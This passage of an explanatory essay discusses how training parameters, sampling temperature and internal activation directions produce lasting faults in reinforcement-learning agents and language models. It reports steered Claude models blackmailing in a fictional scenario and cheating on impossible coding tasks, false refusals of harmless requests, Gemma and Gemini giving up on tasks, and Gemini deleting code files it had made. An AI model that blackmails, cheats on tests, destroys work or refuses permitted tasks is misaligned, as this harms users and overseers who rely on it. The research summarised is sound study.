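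The anxiety-like agents' average of 0.20 has a 95% margin of error of ±0.39, which is exactly what five agents would give if one recovered completely and four did not recover at all. The average therefore does not mean that each agent recovered a little. The trauma-like agents have the same average and margin.

The depression-like agents differed much less from one another, with a margin of ±0.03. Prasad counts their 0.20 as a partial recovery, but that may overstate it. The agents had three actions (turn left, turn right and move forward), so an agent choosing at random would move forward a third of the time. Without the cost, they may have just begun to act more randomly, and there is little sign that they relearned the way to the goal.

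Restoring γ may not be enough to free an agent that a low γ has trapped. For the impulsive agents, the near reward was 0.5, about three steps away, and the far one was 1, about nine steps away. At γ = 0.6, the most impulsive setting, the near reward is worth about ten times as much as the far one. At the normal γ of 0.99, the far reward is worth 0.91 and the near one 0.49. Yet none of the five agents chose the far reward after Prasad restored γ, because they had stopped going far enough to learn what it was now worth.

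Agents trained at γ = 0.99 from the start also took the near reward 46% of the time. Like Jueng's agents with the five-point pit, they often settled for what they found first. This trap therefore occurred even without a low γ, though a low γ made it much worse.

Prasad's experiment separates the effect of a badly set global parameter from the behaviour learned under it. In four of its seven cases, resetting the parameter left most of the bad behaviour in place, although Schulz and Dayan had suggested that a reset might also remove it.

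The evidence is limited. Only γ is a true hyperparameter. The other six settings change what the agent is rewarded for, so at most they resemble a badly set punishment weight. Each test used only five agents, which is very few, especially if each agent recovers either completely or not at all. All the recovery tests used grid worlds and a fixed amount of further training, so they can't show that the behaviour is permanent. If one agent in five recovers within that period, more might do so later. Prasad says that the clinical labels are analogies, which nobody has checked against the behaviour of patients or animals.

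### Making an agent try again

Prasad first tried to help the anxiety-like agents by adding a reward for reaching the feared route. This failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. The method imitates exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared situation without the usual means of escape.

Afterwards, in the original world with no added penalty, the anxiety-like agents chose the large reward beside the lava 93% of the time, and the trauma-like agents took the short route 90% of the time. The margins of error are consistent with complete recovery in 14 of 15 anxiety-like agents and 9 of 10 trauma-like agents. The anxiety-like agents did better than agents that had never had the knob, which chose the large reward only 73% of the time. Some of those undisturbed agents had presumably settled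 for the small, safe reward too early, and exposure would have helped them too.

Exposure works only if the trainer knows that the feared route is safe. If the route were dangerous, the same penalty would still push the agent to take it. Other remedies require less knowledge, but they cause the agent to make mistakes.

The most common remedy is random exploration. If the robot that values acting at −1 is made to act on a random 5% of its choices, it will discover that acting now earns a reward of +1 after about 60 choices instead of 250. But if acting is still bad, the robot loses about 0.05 per choice for as long as the exploration continues. If the reward for failure is −1,000 instead of −1, it loses about 50 per choice. Exploring whatever seems new can be just as harmful. When Prasad gave undisturbed agents a bonus for novelty, they kept walking into lava. In two worlds where ordinary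 agents always succeeded, the agents with the bonus succeeded 6% and 0% of the time.

Denrell and March observe that slower or less precise learning also weakens the hot stove effect, because one bad result then counts for less. The drawback is that the agent stays longer with options that really are bad.

An agent can also learn from what others do. In simulations by Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, each agent saw which options the others chose but not what they earned. Moderate copying led groups back to the risky but better option even when most members would have avoided it alone, because those who still chose it drew others to it. When everyone strongly copied the majority, a whole group could settle on the worse option.

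The study also tested 585 people, 185 alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Those in groups gave others' choices a weight of roughly 10%. Simulations based on their behaviour predicted more risk-taking in groups when the risk was worth taking, and somewhat more in some cases when it was not.

Optimistic starting values keep an agent from abandoning an action after early bad luck. If the robot starts with an estimate of 3 for acting and every attempt yields a reward of −1, its estimate stays above 0 until the fourteenth failure. If it starts at 0, the first failure pushes the estimate below 0. However, the optimistic robot will also fail about fourteen times at every action that is truly bad. The optimism does not return once it has worn off, so it would not help a robot that learned to avoid the office during the renovation.

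If an engineer resets the robot's estimate for acting to 0, level with resting, the robot acts on half its choices and soon learns that conditions have improved. In a large network, the weights that hold one bad estimate are hard to find, so a reset usually erases useful knowledge too, including what the agent has learned about real dangers. Resetting only a few units at a time, which a lecture from McGill University (2026) calls continual backpropagation, kept Dohare's networks able to learn. But an agent that never leaves its dock would still have nothing new to learn from.

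If the only fault was in γ or w, an agent with an accurate model of its surroundings can recalculate its value estimates under the corrected setting without exploring again. If its model is out of date, it still needs to explore to update that model.

Whether a robot should retry a route it avoids depends on how much it would lose if the trial failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the route has become safe, one trial would settle the matter, and a safe route would bring an extra reward of 1 on each of the next 1,000 trips. The expected gain from the trial is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and the expected loss is 0.9 times the loss from a failure, so the robot should try if a failure would lose it less than about 111. If a fall would destroy the robot, a loss of 500, it should stay away, and its avoidance isn't pathological. An engineer can change this calculation by reducing the loss from a failure,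 for example by running the trial in a simulator or by walking beside the robot with a hand on the stop button.

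## Which of these parameters present AI systems have

Prasad's agents could recover only because they kept learning after the bad setting was gone. Most AI systems today don't learn while in use. Their developers train a neural network, freeze its weights and then run it, so most of the global parameters have their effect during training, before anyone uses the system.

### What training leaves behind

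Suppose the courier robot's designer trains it with a discount factor γ of 0.85 and then freezes its network. The robot will never set out for the distant building. It now only turns sensor readings into actions and no longer computes discounted rewards or prediction errors, so it has no γ that could drift or be reset. The only way to correct this is to train it again. The learning rate α and the punishment weight λ are also gone, although their effects remain in the network.

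A robot that keeps learning after deployment still uses all of these parameters, and its experience can change them. Only a robot of this kind can fall into the traps in which a parameter's setting reinforces itself, such as when a low battery lowers γ and the lower γ keeps the robot away from its charger.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are mostly like the frozen robot. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as stateless, meaning the model itself keeps nothing between calls. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages each time. A run of failures therefore can't change the model's weights, but a written record of those failures can affect its next reply.

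### The numbers that shape a language model

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up for reinforcement learning on language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward typically comes once, at the end of the response. Several global numbers control this training, and one of them also applies when people use the model.

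| Setting | When it acts | Likely fault if too low | Likely fault if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, γ | Training | The model gives up on long solutions | Answers are longer than necessary |
| Weight holding the model near its original, k | Training | Performance can collapse | The model stops improving |
| Entropy weight | Training | Answers become too alike | Answers become too random |
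| Penalty weight, λ | Training | Errors cost too little | The model refuses or stops early |
| Sampling temperature | Training and use | The model repeats itself | Answers become too random |

Developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, so a right answer earns the same reward whether it takes ten tokens or ten thousand. At γ = 0.99, a reward received after 1,000 tokens would shrink to about 0.00004 of its value.

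Setting γ slightly below 1 can be useful. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounting shortened one model's answers to school mathematics problems by 22% and another's by 13%, with no significant change in accuracy. The experimenters chose each γ from values that had kept accuracy up during training, so the result shows only that some values of γ below 1 are harmless. In *GEM* (2025), a model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. A lower γ pushed it towards the best strategy, which is to halve the range each time.

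In *ProCredit* (2026), models trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks. The paper calculates that at γ = 0.95, each extra turn takes 5% off the value that earlier turns get from later rewards. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with a lower γ on the reward for correct answers quickly gave up on approaches that didn't soon lead to a correct answer. A short horizon can therefore make a language model give up early, as it did the courier robot, but it is unlikely to explain faults in present chatbots if their developers left γ at 1.

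### Too loose or too tight

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a mathematics model until its score on competition problems peaked, then continued training with different values of k, the strength of the pull towards the original model, which here was the model at its peak. With no pull, the score fell at once. Values from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. At k = 1 the score held steady but did not improve. For comparison, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with k = 0.001.

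According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty barely increases when a model stops giving good answers that the original model gave. They attribute the failure at low k to this weakness, which also let Che's models come to refuse everything.

No value of k suits every case. In *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, the reward stopped rising with k at only 0.001. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared 0.001 with 0.01 and found that, in coding, the stronger pull of 0.01 preserved most of the model's ability to solve problems it could already solve but sharply limited its gains on others. The effect of a fixed k can also grow during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the pull helped keep answers varied but increasingly dominated training until the updates dwindled.

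If k is too high, the model changes little, as it would if the learning rate were too low. It will therefore be inactive only if the original model was already inactive.

### When every answer becomes the same

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If a model is equally likely to try each of four methods on a problem, the entropy of that choice is about 1.39. If it picks one method 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.17. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how training can drive entropy very low, which researchers call entropy collapse. Models with a worse collapse also had less accurate confidence in their answers.

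Such a collapse can sustain itself much as the hot stove effect does. Suppose a new problem calls for a method that the model now picks 1% of the time. If training gives the model eight attempts, there is only an 8% chance that it will try this method at least once, compared with 90% when all four methods were equally likely.

Engineers can add a weighted bonus for entropy. According to Yang and colleagues, too small a weight fails to prevent the collapse and too large a weight makes the model too random, yet some teams get strong results with no bonus at all. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a fixed weight is not enough. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites findings that raising the sampling temperature only postpones the collapse. Some methods instead adjust the entropy weight during training to keep entropy near a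 target. This adjustable weight affects everything the model learns, but it isn't a mood-like modulator because it depends on how varied the answers are, not on how well the model is doing.

Entropy collapse is a lasting failure, but a collapsed model may answer every question confidently in the same way rather than become pessimistic or inactive. *Revisiting Entropy* found that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, so learning does not have to cause collapse.

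### Refusing harmless requests

In an everyday chatbot, the closest thing to inaction is a false refusal, in which the model declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. A badly set penalty could cause false refusals, as it did in Che's experiments. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a related danger, that a penalty for every step might teach a model to end its response early instead of solving the problem.

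But the best recent evidence on false refusals suggests that they come from the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the example answers used in safety training into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the stock refusals encouraged models to react to superficial cues. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and were rarely less safe. No model tested had more than 80 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest chatbots. Still, the experiments changed how often models refused without changing any global number, so a chatbot can refuse too much without having a badly set penalty.

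### The setting that remains in use

The sampling temperature, τ (tau), still affects a model's choices after training. It is the inverse of β, so a low temperature makes the model favor the highest-scoring option more strongly. Suppose a model partway through a problem scores "repeat the last step" only 0.1 higher than "move on". At τ = 1, it repeats the step 52% of the time, and the chance of ten repeats in a row is about 0.2%. At τ = 0.01, it almost always repeats the step, and it will keep doing so if the scores stay the same.

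*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open reasoning models on competition mathematics, and at low temperatures all of them looped, repeating the same text endlessly. One small model looped in 30% of its responses when it always took the highest-scoring token, while the larger model it was trained to imitate hardly looped at all. Most models looped more on harder problems. Temperature is therefore only part of the cause, and it contributes by amplifying small errors that the model learned in training.

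This is the clearest case of one number producing a persistent failure in a deployed language model. But an operator or user usually sets the temperature to a constant, so it doesn't change when the model fails. Anyone with access to the setting can change it without retraining the model.

### Directions inside the network

A large network might also contain something like a global parameter that nobody designed. As a language model processes each token, its activity at any layer is a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a pattern across that list. Researchers can measure how strongly the pattern is present, and they can also add more of it while the model runs, which is called steering.

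In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits, and named these directions persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each vector is the model's average activity when it displays a trait minus its average activity when it doesn't. Adding or subtracting this vector can strengthen or suppress the trait without retraining.

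Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for similar directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each emotion, averaged its activity over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. Then they steered the model by adding the resulting patterns to its activity, and observed its behavior. A strength of 0.05 means the added pattern was 5% as large as the model's typical activity at that layer.

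| What the researchers measured | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score for an activity | "Blissful", 0.5 | Up by 212 points |
| Preference score for an activity | "Hostile", 0.5 | Down by 303 points |
| Blackmail in one fictional scenario | None | 22% of runs |
| Blackmail in the same scenario | "Desperate", 0.05 | 72% |
| Blackmail in the same scenario | "Calm", 0.05 | 0% |
| Cheating on seven impossible coding tasks | "Desperate", −0.1 | About 5% |
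| Cheating on the same tasks | "Desperate", 0.1 | About 70% |

The preference scores work like chess ratings. On the usual scale, if an activity's score rises by 212 points, the model would choose it about 77% of the time over an activity it had previously ranked equally. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

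These are large effects on very different tasks, but they don't fit a single parameter that runs from good mood to bad. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" made the model more willing to do something drastic rather than inactive, and in some coding runs the text showed no visible sign of emotion.

Hong (2026), in *Emotion Vectors*, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model. Nine of eleven checks succeeded, so such directions are not unique to Claude, but steering affected the smaller model differently.

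### Emotion or mood?

The emotion directions meet two of the four criteria for a mood-like modulator, because they act across tasks and alter what the model chooses. They can also respond to outcomes. In one coding session, the "desperate" direction grew stronger as the model's attempts failed and weakened when the model passed the tests by cheating.

These directions resemble moods less well in how slowly they change. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also trained a detector for a lasting emotional state, which worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents the passages that activated it most strongly had little emotional content. The model might still keep track of a lasting state by looking back at earlier text, but on present evidence these directions behave more like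 emotions than moods.

Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that this and two similar studies leave open what role the internal states play. A direction might be part of the model's portrayal of a character, or part of a judgement about what is good or bad. The model does use the same emotion directions for the user, people in stories and the assistant. If the directions are part of a portrayal, their influence may end when the scene changes.

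Training can nevertheless shift them lastingly. Just before it replied, the finished Claude had stronger activity for "brooding" and "gloomy" than the original network, and weaker activity for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shift was much the same for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, so it resembles a mood fixed by training. But it didn't seem to make the model generally pessimistic. The finished model's preferences among activities were close to the original's, except that it ranked harmful tasks lower.

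*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader direction in three open models. This direction runs from the usual helpful assistant to other characters, such as ghosts and bards. The models stayed near the assistant end in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or pressed them about their own nature. Models were more likely to give harmful answers when they were further from the assistant end.

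The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on this direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, even though the drift looks slow when averaged over many conversations. A change of subject might quickly bring the model back. When Lu and colleagues kept two of the models within their normal range on this direction, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

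### A mood kept in the text

A chatbot rereads its conversation before each reply, so the conversation can carry a record of recent failures. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine language models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. For the largest model they tested from Gemma, Google's family of open models, the average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of that model's eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, compared with less than 1% of conversations with models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

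This frustration built up over several outcomes and sometimes changed what a model did next. Gemma wrote that it gave up, and one Gemini model wrote that it would no longer respond to messages containing only "Wrong". Giving up on an impossible puzzle is reasonable, so these refusals are not necessarily pathological. But when Soligo and colleagues had models continue an already extremely frustrated reply, none consistently recovered.

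Gemma's problem seems to come from the later stages of its training. Before those stages, it was about as prone to frustration as two comparable models, whose later training made them calmer. Brief further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%, without hurting its performance on tests of ability. But when the retrained model started in the middle of an extreme outburst, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The researchers couldn't examine Google's training process, so they don't know what had amplified the frustration, and their results don't trace the problem to a single badly set parameter.

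Engineers can also give a language model a mood on purpose. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), separate software keeps an emotional state and feeds it into the model's prompt. A parameter called inertia sets how strongly the state resists change. If the state keeps 90% of its old value at each turn, half of a disturbance is gone after about seven turns; if it keeps 99%, that takes 69 turns. Agents with moderate inertia recovered gradually, but those with too much stayed stuck in one state even after the situation had changed. A single parameter can therefore produce a lasting fault in this system, although an engineer set that parameter and can change it.

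| Candidate | Acts across tasks | Changes slowly | Responds to outcomes | Alters later learning or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Yes | No, usually constant | No | Yes |
| Emotion directions in Claude | Yes | No lasting state found | Yes, in some cases | Yes |
| Assistant direction | Yes | Doubtful | Not shown | Yes |
| Frustration in Gemma's conversations | Only within a conversation | Over several turns | Yes | Sometimes |
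| Added emotional state | Yes, by design | Yes | To events in the conversation | Yes |

### Gemini's self-critical loops

The best-known reports of a chatbot that seemed depressed are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* covers complaints from June to early August 2025 that Google's Gemini repeatedly condemned itself while attempting tasks. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* describes a session in which Gemini wrote that it could no longer be trusted and then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer reports that in another session Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times after failing to fix a coding error.

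Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. His post did not explain what started the loops. They could be a fault in how the model generates text, like the endless repetition at low temperatures, since a phrase that has already appeared many times may become more likely to appear again. Training may also, or instead, have taught Gemini to respond to failure with self-criticism, as it apparently taught Gemma. Users' screenshots don't show the sampling temperature or the model's internal activity, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Google could rerun the same conversations at several temperatures. If changing the temperature stopped the repetition but not the self-criticism, the two would probably have different causes.
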